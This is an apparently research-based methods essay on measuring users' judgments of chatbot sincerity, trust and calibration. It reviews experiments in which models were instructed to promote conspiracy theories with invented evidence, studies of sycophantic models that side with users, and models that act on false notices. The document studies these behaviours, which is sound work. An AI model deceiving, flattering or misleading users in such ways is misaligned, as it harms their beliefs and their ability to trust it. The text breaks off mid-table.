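Most surveys about chatbots ask about something close to sincerity rather than sincerity itself. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a kettle has no known fault. She might think the chatbot is sincere but has outdated records, or suspect that the shop told it to say so but believe the kettle is fine. She might like its manner, or trust it on most subjects, without believing it about kettles. She might also buy the kettle only because it is cheap. Judged sincerity, judged accuracy, liking, general trust and willingness to rely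 on the model can all differ, so each needs its own question.

### What people mean by "honest"

"Is this chatbot honest?" is a poor question because people disagree about what honesty requires. In *When liars are considered honest*, Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues distinguish belief-speaking (saying what one believes) from fact-speaking (saying what the evidence supports). They use this distinction to explain why 75% of Republicans in an April 2018 poll considered Donald Trump honest, although fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims during his presidency. A supporter who judges honesty by belief-speaking can call a claim honest as long as Trump seems to believe it, even if the evidence contradicts it.

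This is plausible, but Lewandowsky and colleagues leave open whether it explains why people accept the falsehoods. Some respondents may just be showing loyalty. In one experiment they cite, people saw photographs of two presidential inaugurations and had to pick the larger crowd. Of the highly educated Trump supporters, 26% chose the photograph of Trump's, which was visibly less crowded. Brand loyalty might have a similar but milder effect on ratings of chatbots, so it makes sense to hide the names of the model and its developer unless the tester wants to study the brand's effect.

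Research on trust in organisations offers a second useful distinction. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, set out its three components of trustworthiness:

- Ability is having the skills and expertise for the matter at hand.
- Benevolence is wanting to benefit the person who trusts, rather than acting out of self-interest.
- Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts shares.

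On this account, trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not one can monitor them. Sincerity falls mainly under integrity, but integrity is much broader. The questionnaire that Lerman and Dover adapted measures a manager's integrity with questions about fairness, values and consistency, as well as whether the manager sticks to their word. A user could dislike a chatbot's values and still think it sincere. Benevolence also differs from sincerity, because a well-meaning speaker may tell a comforting lie.

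### Writing the questions

The items below are examples for a seven-point scale, on which 1 means "strongly disagree" and 7 means "strongly agree".

| Sample item | What it captures |
|---|---|
| The chatbot told me what it takes to be true. | Judged sincerity |
| The chatbot wanted me to believe something it had reason to doubt. | Judged insincerity (reverse the score) |
| The chatbot would have said the same if nobody stood to gain. | Judged sincerity, where there is a possible motive to mislead |
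| The chatbot's answer is correct. | Judged accuracy |
| The chatbot knows a lot about this subject. | Ability |
| The chatbot was trying to help me. | Benevolence |
| I liked the way the chatbot talked to me. | Liking |
| I would leave an important question to this chatbot. | General trust |
| I would act on this answer without checking it. | Willingness to rely on it |

Some people will object that a chatbot can't want or believe anything. With a "does not apply to a chatbot" option, they can say so instead of guessing at a number. The tester should report how many people choose it, because an average that leaves them out covers only people willing to rate a chatbot's sincerity.

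It also helps to ask a few people what they think each item means before using it. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels showing how confident a chatbot was. Some took "85% confident" to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The word "sincere" is probably at least as ambiguous when applied to a machine.

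### Showing matched answers

If two answers differ in correctness, length and tone, the tester can't tell which difference changed the ratings. To study one feature, the tester should keep everything else the same and randomly assign each person to see one version or the other.

A tester comparing two models can't match their answers in every respect, because the test is about how those answers differ. But the tester can use only questions that both models answered correctly, and can spread participants across many questions. If everyone rates the same pair of answers, the result may hold only for that pair.

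Two experiments on a science chatbot, published in 2026, show how matching can isolate the cause of a difference in ratings. In both, researchers asked German adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them a conversation on the subject. In the second experiment, 1,059 people received equivalent information, but the researchers told some that it came from a chatbot called ChatAI and others that it came from a human scientist. On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot's trustworthiness 5.11 on average and the scientist's 5.64. They rated the information itself 4.96 when it was attributed to the chatbot and 5.38 when it was attributed to the scientist. Because the content was matched, the differences must come from who people thought was speaking. The researchers had predicted the opposite result because they thought people see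 machines as more objective.

The trustworthiness scale had 14 items covering expertise, integrity and benevolence, and the main analysis combined them into one score, so the result doesn't show that people thought the chatbot less sincere. The scientist also had a professor's title, so the gap could be largely about expertise.

In the first experiment, half of the 508 participants read a disclaimer saying that the sources of ChatAI's data were unknown and might be of poor quality. Their ratings of trustworthiness and credibility did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no disclaimer. Of all participants, 55% failed a check on what they had been told about the data, but leaving them out did not change the result. Without that check, a tester would not know whether people had read the disclaimer and dismissed it or never noticed it.

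People's ratings were far more closely related to their general attitude to chatbots than to the disclaimer. For trustworthiness, the effect sizes were 0.55 and 0.07. Random assignment balances such attitudes between the groups on average, but testers who also want to adjust for them should ask about them before showing any answers. The German researchers asked afterwards, so the conversation may have influenced the reported attitudes.

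Participants in both experiments only read a conversation, and ratings can change quickly once people use a chatbot themselves. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people to look for problematic or unfair responses from a chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any such responses. Ratings of two models are therefore comparable only if people have used both models for about the same time before rating them.

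### How many people to ask

Suppose model A gets an average sincerity rating of 5.2 and model B gets 4.8, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. The standardized difference, known as Cohen's d, is

d = (5.2 − 4.8) ÷ 1.2 = 0.33

This is a modest difference. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who rated A will have given a higher rating than a random person who rated B about 59% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

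n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ 0.111 ≈ 142

The two groups together need 284 people. Detecting half the difference, 0.2 points, would take about four times as many, or about 565 per group. For comparison, the gap between ChatAI and the scientist is about 0.33 in credibility and about 0.50 in trustworthiness.

The calculation assumes that each person gives one rating. If 30 people rate ten answers each, the 300 ratings are not independent, because some people rate every answer generously. The analysis has to allow for differences between people and between questions.

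### Asking again after revealing the answer

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one conversation, in which a chatbot explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either correct or incorrect. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw an indicator of how reliable it was, such as a confidence label, a percentage or icons for its sources. Participants studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The researchers then told them whether the answer was correct and asked them to repeat some of the ratings.

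Before learning which answers were correct, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 respectively. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low confidence scored 3.62, so high confidence raised ratings about as much as correctness did.

The type of indicator made only small differences to trust, and these disappeared after the reveal. The standardized difference in trust between correct and incorrect answers, however, rose from 0.08 to 1.94.

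People answered questions about accuracy, trust, their overall impression, whether the chatbot gave enough information to judge its answer, and whether they would use or recommend it, but not about whether it was sincere. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer turned out to be wrong. They may have decided that the chatbot was incompetent, that it had misled them, or both.

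Asking users to rate the chatbot's sincerity before and after the reveal would help separate these explanations, and would also test whether the question measures sincerity. If people think the chatbot made an honest mistake, its accuracy rating should fall much further than its sincerity rating. In another condition, the tester could reveal that the answer was right but that a manufacturer had paid for the chatbot to recommend its product. The sincerity rating should then fall even though the accuracy rating does not, and if it falls only when the answer is wrong, the question is measuring accuracy instead.

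### Adding a measure of behaviour

People risk nothing by saying they trust a chatbot, so testers should also record what people do with its advice. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) had 135 people discuss three emails with a chatbot that helped them spot phishing, which is an attempt to steal information by posing as someone trustworthy. The chatbot recommended treating each email as safe or suspicious, and the participant then followed or rejected the recommendation by clicking one of two buttons. A tester could also give people a link to a reliable source and record whether they open it before deciding.

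Asking people about their habits is a poor way to find out whether they would check a particular answer. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, 39 said they never verified answers and 14 said they always did. Almost everyone else was somewhere in between, so it is hard to tell from their responses when they would check.

Ratings can also be a poor guide to decisions, even when they predict other ratings well. Lerman and Dover had about 1,000 people read a description of someone, make a decision about that person and rate their character. Ratings of a manager's integrity correlated at 0.73 with answers to a questionnaire about trusting the manager. In other scenarios, integrity ratings correlated at 0.43 with the hours people would leave a child with a babysitter, 0.11 with the size of a loan and 0.02 with the size of a donation. However, the decisions were hypothetical,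 and people may name very different sums for reasons unrelated to trust.

Behaviour has the opposite weakness, since it shows whether users rely on a model, but not why. A user may think a source is biased but follow its advice because the advice is plausible, or think a source is sincere but check its advice because the stakes are high. Researchers can narrow down the reason by comparing questions of similar difficulty and importance that differ in whether the operator has something to gain. If customers check what a shop's chatbot says about a kettle's faults more often than what it says about removing limescale, they probably doubt its sincerity as well as its knowledge.

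Asking for a rating first can also change how participants behave afterwards. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five language models rate the credibility of false notices and then asked them to carry out what the notices requested. Without the rating, the models carried out harmful requests 15 percentage points more often on average. People may react differently, but a question about sincerity could easily make them wary. Recording behaviour first is safer, as is asking only a random half of participants for ratings beforehand.

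### Testing whether the items measure one thing

Averaging several sincerity items reduces noise, but the average is meaningful only if the items measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha, described earlier, cannot show that they do. Suppose a scale has three items about sincerity and three about competence. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.7, and items on different subjects correlate at 0.3. Alpha for all six is 0.84, which most researchers would call good, even though the scale mixes two judgments. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together, should separate the sincerity items from the competence items.

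Dregger and colleagues' questionnaire on chatbot personality had 90 items and seven planned dimensions, including honesty. The honesty items covered openness about intentions, transparency about data, clarity about legal limits, and manipulation. In their first experiment, with 172 people, honesty did not emerge as a factor. The manipulation items instead joined items about controlling behaviour in a factor that the researchers named Machiavellianism.

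In the phishing experiment, a smaller honesty factor did appear, made up only of transparency and legal limits. Its correlation with Machiavellianism was −0.12, so people who found the chatbot transparent were only slightly less likely to find it manipulative. A second experiment, with 88 people, produced alphas above 0.9 for several planned dimensions but no stable set of factors.

These samples are small for such a long questionnaire, and the factors might change in a larger sample. Still, the results are a good reason to check that "it was open with me" and "it tried to manipulate me" measure the same thing before averaging them. Neither item quite measures sincerity. For example, a chatbot can explain exactly how it handles a customer's data and then lie about a product.

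### When competence passes for honesty

Even well-written items can fail if people form one overall impression and use it to answer everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Lerman and Dover's descriptions varied competence, benevolence and integrity independently, so a person's competence gave no information about their integrity. Yet ratings of competence and integrity had correlations of 0.34 to 0.78 across the five scenarios, and ratings of benevolence and integrity had correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Some of this may come from people who rate everyone high or everyone low, but that would make the traits just as hard to distinguish.

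Lerman and Dover's participants were judging people, but ratings of chatbots show signs of the same problem. In the two German experiments, perceived objectivity strongly predicted trustworthiness (standardized coefficients of 0.84 and 0.85). The researchers took this to mean that people trust a source because they find it objective. But participants answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so they could equally have been reporting a single impression twice. Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that users judge a chatbot's trustworthiness from surface cues, particularly how well it performs and how useful it is.

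A developer could therefore raise a chatbot's sincerity score by making it more knowledgeable, without making it more honest. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.4 points on sincerity and 0.6 points on competence. If, among people rating the same model, each extra point of competence goes with an extra half point of sincerity, the competence gap would account for 0.3 of the 0.4 points. Reporting the sincerity gap both with and without an adjustment for competence is better than reporting only the unadjusted gap. However, the adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because deciding that a speaker is sincere may also lead people to think it more competent. Comparing answers matched for apparent competence is more convincing because it reduces the difference before users rate the models. The answers should also match in conversational style and flattery, since both can change how sincere a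 model seems.

### Using a model instead of human raters

Asking a language model how people would react is faster and cheaper than recruiting hundreds of them. Kanaan and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in this role. For each of a large number of AI-written texts, the model estimated how credible an average reader would find the text and whether people would share it. It accepted texts that did well on both. Two people then rated the trustworthiness of 180 of the texts from 1 to 5 without seeing the model's judgments.

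The judge's assessments correlated only weakly with the human ratings. Its AUC was 0.594, which means that an accepted text had a higher human rating than a rejected one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The correlation between the judge's credibility score and the average human rating was 0.22.

Some of the weakness comes from the human ratings. The two people gave the same rating to only 46% of the texts, and one averaged 3.53 while the other averaged 2.75. No judge can closely match such unreliable ratings, but a standard correction for this noise raises the correlation only to about 0.3. The AUC may also understate how well the judge assessed credibility, because when the judge rejected a text, it was usually because the text seemed unlikely to spread, not because it lacked credibility. A newer model might do better than GPT-4o-mini, but showing that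 would require human ratings of chatbots' sincerity, which this test did not collect.

People agreed much more when they compared two texts and either chose the more trustworthy one or called it a tie. They gave the same verdict on 87% of 200 pairs, which suggests that a tester with few raters should ask them to compare answers instead of scoring each one. The judge still did little better than chance. In 46 pairs, the judge had accepted one text and rejected the other, and both people had chosen the same winner. They chose the text the judge had accepted in 29 of those pairs (63%), which is within the range that guessing could produce.

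Model raters can also separate qualities more sharply than people do. In the scenario about the manager, the correlation between competence and integrity was 0.54 for people but 0.13 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratings fit the theory better, but a tester who wants to predict users' opinions needs ratings that include the halo effect. Asking a model to rate its own personality is no better. Dregger and colleagues cite research in which models' self-descriptions were highly consistent but generally failed to predict their behaviour as human observers saw it.

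A model judge can still help prepare a study, for instance by flagging pairs of answers that differ in tone. If a tester also uses one to supplement human ratings by rating more answers, people should rate a random sample of those answers, and the report should give the correlation between the model's ratings and theirs.

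## What makes a model seem honest whether or not it is

Researchers have tested how users' judgments change when a chatbot's tone changes but its knowledge doesn't, and when it is instructed to argue for something it would deny if asked neutrally. Most of these studies measured trust, credibility or agreement, and only a few asked about anything close to sincerity.

### Conversational style and warmth

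Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false health advice. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, and the answers varied in how conversational they were. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

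People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest that chatty replies weaken the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgments or detect emotions. They measured trust and credibility, so people may have thought the chatty assistant better informed, better intentioned or both. Every answer was false, so the experiment also can't show whether the style makes people worse at telling good advice from bad or just more trusting of all advice.

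In a second experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people received six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. The answers were wrong half the time. Some people saw neutral answers. Others saw those answers rewritten in a warm style, with the same information but with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

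The odds that people would choose the chatbot's wrong answer were roughly twice as high when it was warm as when it was neutral. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of agreeing with the warm one. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because it was statistically significant (p = 0.030), while the effect on agreement with right answers was not (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size, so warmth probably makes people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. The experiment measured whether people agreed with the chatbot, not whether they thought it was sincere, and someone can choose a friendly chatbot's answer without thinking about its motives.

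Warmth matters less for trust than apparent competence does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly students, each had 18 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, they varied cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

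| Quality | Rise in trust | Rise in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | 0.49 |

Most of each rise came between the minimal and medium levels, so a moderately warm chatbot gains little by becoming warmer. The effects may be larger than in ordinary use, because each person encountered all nine combinations and could compare a capable chatbot with a deliberately poor one. Kadambi and colleagues asked about trust, not honesty. The large effect of competence fits the halo effect described earlier.

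### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

A model's manner can stay much the same whether or not what it says is true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence.

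The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. An automated fact-check found that 26.5% of the model's supporting claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. People still rated the model at least as highly on every question when it promoted a theory as when it argued against one.

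| Question | Scale | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much new information did it give? | 1 to 10 | 6.15 | 5.14 | 0.37 |
| How strong were its arguments? | 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 3.84 | 0.33 |
| Was it adversarial or collaborative? | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Was it unbiased or biased? | −2 to 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Rise in general trust in AI | 1 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

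None of these questions is about sincerity. The one about bias comes closest, and people saw no difference in bias between a model instructed to mislead them and one instructed to correct them. The trust question was about whether people generally trust "AI technologies like ChatGPT", so it is only indirect evidence of trust in the chatbot they had just used. The difference in trust was also very small. The second experiment repeated the test with the ordinary version of GPT-4o and 814 people. The ratings followed the same pattern, but the difference in trust narrowly missed statistical significance.

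One passage in the paper reports the reverse: across all four experiments, in conversations where the model followed its instructions, people rated it more highly when it argued against the theory. The labels in that passage may be swapped, or the later experiments may have gone the other way. Until that is settled, it is safest to cite the result for the first two experiments only.

The higher ratings suggest that a model can make many more false claims without losing users' good opinion, but they don't show that people prefer falsehoods. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued for one was taking their suspicions seriously instead of challenging them. Costello and colleagues suggest this as one reason the model promoting the theory seemed more collaborative.

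A model can also mislead people without making many false claims. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in favour of the theories dropped to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points in the second experiment to 4.6, partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. When it promoted a theory, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as Mary did when John asked about her ex-boyfriend.

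The fourth experiment compared four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. Of the three, Gemini made the highest share of false claims (88.6%) and raised belief the least, while Claude made the lowest share (40.7%) and raised belief the most. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

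### Flattery and agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on sycophancy. In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

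People trusted the model more when it took their side. In the live conversations, agreement raised "moral trust" by 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and "performance trust", which is about capability, by 0.43. The paper's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), defines moral trust as seeing the model as moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, with integrity and goodwill. "Truthful" and "genuine" are close to sincerity. But a model that takes the user's side will also seem considerate, and the combined score doesn't show whether it seemed more truthful too.

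In written comments, users often called the agreeable model "objective", "fair" or "honest", though it would have sided with anyone who talked to it. According to the preprint, comments about objectivity were about equally common for the agreeable model and the critical one.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the agreeable model only with one that told people they had behaved badly, and not with a neutral model. The difference of 0.45 points could therefore mean that agreement raises trust, that criticism lowers it, or both. A neutral condition is hard to design because people often took a reply without a verdict as approval.

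One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied the tone of the reply, which was either neutral or intimate and casual, like a close friend's. With a neutral tone, taking the writer's side raised moral trust by 0.61 points. The friendly tone reduced that effect by 0.57, leaving almost none if the analysis used the neutral tone as its baseline. The confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from about 0 to 1.14, but the result suggests that agreement may stop raising moral trust when the reply is too friendly.

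Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar pattern with a measure much closer to sincerity. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot. The chatbot either argued for whichever side the user took or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Afterwards, participants rated three statements about the chatbot: its responses felt artificial, its messages seemed insincere, and it was pretending to please its users. Sun and Wang reversed the scores, so a higher number on the seven-point scale means the chatbot seemed more authentic.

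| Tone | Chatbot sided with the user | Chatbot gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Siding with users made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also complimented them, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. The second result is more worrying, because the chatbot had instructions to play down anything that counted against the user's view. One man who talked to the version with the neutral tone noticed that it agreed with him, but thought this was because he was making good points.

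This evidence is weaker than it looks. The interaction between tone and agreement is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the standard errors of the four averages are about 0.2, so neither of the two differences would be significant on its own. People also rated the complimentary chatbot only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral one, though the same instructions had produced a gap of 0.70 in a pretest. Everyone discussed the same topic, which few people are likely to take personally.

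Together with Cheng and colleagues' result on tone, though, this makes it plausible that users treat praise as a warning sign and overlook agreement that comes without praise. If a developer responded to complaints about flattery by removing the compliments but left the model just as ready to agree, the chatbot could seem more sincere without being more honest.

Moral trust can depend more on who people think wrote a reply than on whose side it takes. In the other experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply, although an AI had written all of them. This raised moral trust by 1.09 points, while replies that took the writer's side raised it by 0.68.

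### Admitting doubt

A model that is 60% sure of an answer is more honest, on the wider accounts of honesty, if it says so than if it states the answer flatly. It is much less clear that users see it that way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how people and models express uncertainty, argues that overconfidence undermines models' trustworthiness and that models should convey doubt more as people do. Users might take "I'm not certain" as a sign of candour, but they might also think that the model doesn't know the subject or that its developer is avoiding blame.

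The closest evidence comes from Warren and colleagues, who tested confidence labels but asked about accuracy, trust and overall impressions, not sincerity. A label beside an answer may also affect users differently from doubt expressed in the chatbot's own words.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities and found that a pessimistic attitude lowered trust by 0.22 points compared with an optimistic one, while speaking with more or less authority made no detectable difference. These results also leave open whether users trust a chatbot less when it sounds unsure, because a chatbot can lack authority without admitting any doubt and can be pessimistic with complete confidence.

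A direct test would show people a right or wrong answer, with or without an expression of doubt, and have them rate sincerity and accuracy separately. They should rate both again after learning the right answer, because expressing doubt may help only then. Suppose a wrong answer gets a sincerity rating of 5.2 when stated flatly and 4.9 when hedged, and the ratings fall to 3.4 and 4.5 after the right answer is revealed. The hedged answer would rate 0.3 points lower than the flat one at first, but 1.1 points higher afterward. Researchers who collected only the first rating would conclude that admitting doubt makes a model seem less honest.

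### When users catch on

People sometimes detect insincerity without help. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 26 of those who talked to the complimentary chatbot that sided with them wrote that it seemed too agreeable, and some called it disingenuous or manipulative. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. The chatbot's manner gave them a clue that users of the neutral version, which agreed just as readily, mostly lacked.

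Corrections can undo much of the damage to people's beliefs. After the first conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told everyone who had talked to the model promoting the theory that it had probably given them false claims, then had another model rebut those claims one by one. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The researchers didn't measure opinions of the chatbot after the correction, so it isn't clear whether people then thought it dishonest. Outside an experiment, few users will receive a correction so soon or so closely matched to what they were told.

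People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by about 9 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. When the models argued against it, that share fell by 24 points on average. Someone can believe a claim more after talking to a persuasive chatbot but still not trust the chatbot enough to repeat the claim under their own name.

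Checking tools are less reliable than they might seem. Liao and Sundar gave some people a small warning icon, some a button they had to click to check the answer, some an optional button, and some nothing. McVerry reports that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option, and that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the icon.

Results from the optional button are hard to interpret because people who already doubted an answer are more likely to check it. If people who click give an average rating of 3 and people who don't click give an average of 5, the button may still have changed nobody's mind. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers decided at random who had to click it. Comparing everyone who had that button with everyone who had no button gives a fair estimate of how checking affects ratings.

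In ordinary use, people seem to check a chatbot's answers more out of habit than because an answer looks suspicious. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record which websites people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none. Neither the chatbot's warmth nor the correctness of its answer detectably affected whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check.

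Checking also helps only if it leads to the right answer. Opening other AI tools, including AI search summaries, was associated with better accuracy, but opening ordinary websites was not. This may not hold for most questions, because the researchers chose ones with confusing or contradictory search results.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured how much people trusted a chatbot and how objective they thought it was, and asked them how right they had been in a dispute and whether they should apologise. As the title indicates, the labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on how they judged themselves. A tester who recorded only the ratings of the chatbot might wrongly conclude that the labels had protected users.

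### Controls for a credibility study

The most useful control is to vary honesty as well as manner. Most of these experiments changed a chatbot's style, its side in an argument or its accuracy, and did not establish what the model believed. A tester could write four replies for the shop's chatbot, with a warm and a curt version that disclose the kettle's fault and a warm and a curt version that deny it. The tester would confirm that the model believes the kettle is faulty by asking it neutrally, as MASK does. The average sincerity ratings might look like this:

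| Manner | Discloses the fault | Denies the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Curt | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Here, tone changes the rating by 0.9 points, while honesty changes it by 0.1. Customers would rate a warm chatbot that lies as much more sincere than a curt one that tells the truth, so a higher rating would be poor evidence that a chatbot is more honest. A tester who compared only the two warm versions would learn that customers can't detect the lie, but not how much tone affects their ratings.

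The experiments above suggest several other precautions:

- **Include true answers.** If every answer is false, a rise in trust could mean that users have become more gullible or just more trusting of everything.
- **Separate agreement from falsehood.** Recruit people on both sides of a question, so that each version of the answer agrees with some of them and contradicts others.
- **Add a neutral condition.** Without one, a reward for flattery looks the same as a penalty for criticism. Pretest it, since users may take silence as approval.
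- **Check that people noticed the change.** If they rate a "complimentary" chatbot as barely more complimentary than the neutral one, a finding of no effect means little.
- **Match everything else.** That includes length, which can affect users' confidence by itself, and what people believe about who is speaking.
- **Use several topics.** People may react differently to flattery about their marriage and flattery about their views on cars.

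The tester should also report each sincerity item separately, because scales with similar names can measure different things. *A funny companion* (2025), a study of jokes that people believed came from an AI or a person, measured chatbots' sincerity with three items: "insincere" to "sincere", "artificial" to "genuine" and "performed" to "heartfelt". It used "dishonest" to "honest" to measure trustworthiness. A chatbot that told customers about a faulty kettle in flat, mechanical prose could do badly on two of the three sincerity items while saying exactly what it believed.

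## Measuring the gap between the model's confidence and its users' trust

Suppose a model names Amundsen in 75% of its answers, and users rate its sincerity at 5.2 out of 7. The two numbers are on different scales, so a tester can't tell from them whether users trust the model too much. The tester has to measure the model's confidence and users' trust in the same answer and in the same units, usually as the probability that the answer is correct.

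*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's confidence with users' confidence in its answers and defines two gaps. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the share of answers that are correct, and the calibration gap is how much worse users' calibration is than the model's. The discrimination gap is how much worse users are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

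### Putting the two measurements on one scale

To measure users' trust, the tester shows people a question and the model's answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct, from 0 to 100%. Warren and colleagues used five-point scales, as did *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). These ratings are harder to compare with a model's confidence, because 4 out of 5 doesn't mean 80%. They can still show whether users rate right answers above wrong ones, since that doesn't require converting the ratings to percentages.

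Testers commonly measure a model's confidence by reading the probability it assigns to its answer, asking it for a percentage, or sampling many answers and counting how many agree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold set under one prompt may not hold under another. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's, but were not better calibrated. It recommends putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence rating.

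Asking the model for a percentage seems the riskiest way to measure its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task and found that, for five of them, stated confidence did not help identify which answers were right. A tester should choose a method before collecting users' ratings, because switching methods could widen or close the gap without any change in the model or its users.

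When users estimate the probability that an answer is correct, they are judging the model's accuracy, not its sincerity. Steyvers and colleagues treat these estimates as evidence of how confident people think the model is, but a user might think the model is certain and wrong. It makes sense to add a second question, such as "If you asked the chatbot this ten more times, how often would it give the same answer?" If users say nine times and the true figure is six, the answer has misled them about the model, whether or not it is correct.

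### A worked example with ten questions

Suppose a tester puts ten questions to a model and averages the ratings that users give each answer.

| Question | Model's confidence | Users' confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | No |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Yes |
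| 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | No |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.85 | No |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | No |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 6 of 10 |

The averages match exactly, so a tester who compared only those would find no gap. But users trust the four wrong answers more than the six right ones, with an average trust of 0.79 for the wrong answers and 0.64 for the right ones. The model's average confidence is 0.53 for the wrong answers and 0.82 for the right ones.

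To compute the calibration gap, the tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers.

| Whose confidence | Group | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.75 or higher | 5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Model | Below 0.75 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Users | 0.75 or higher | 3 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
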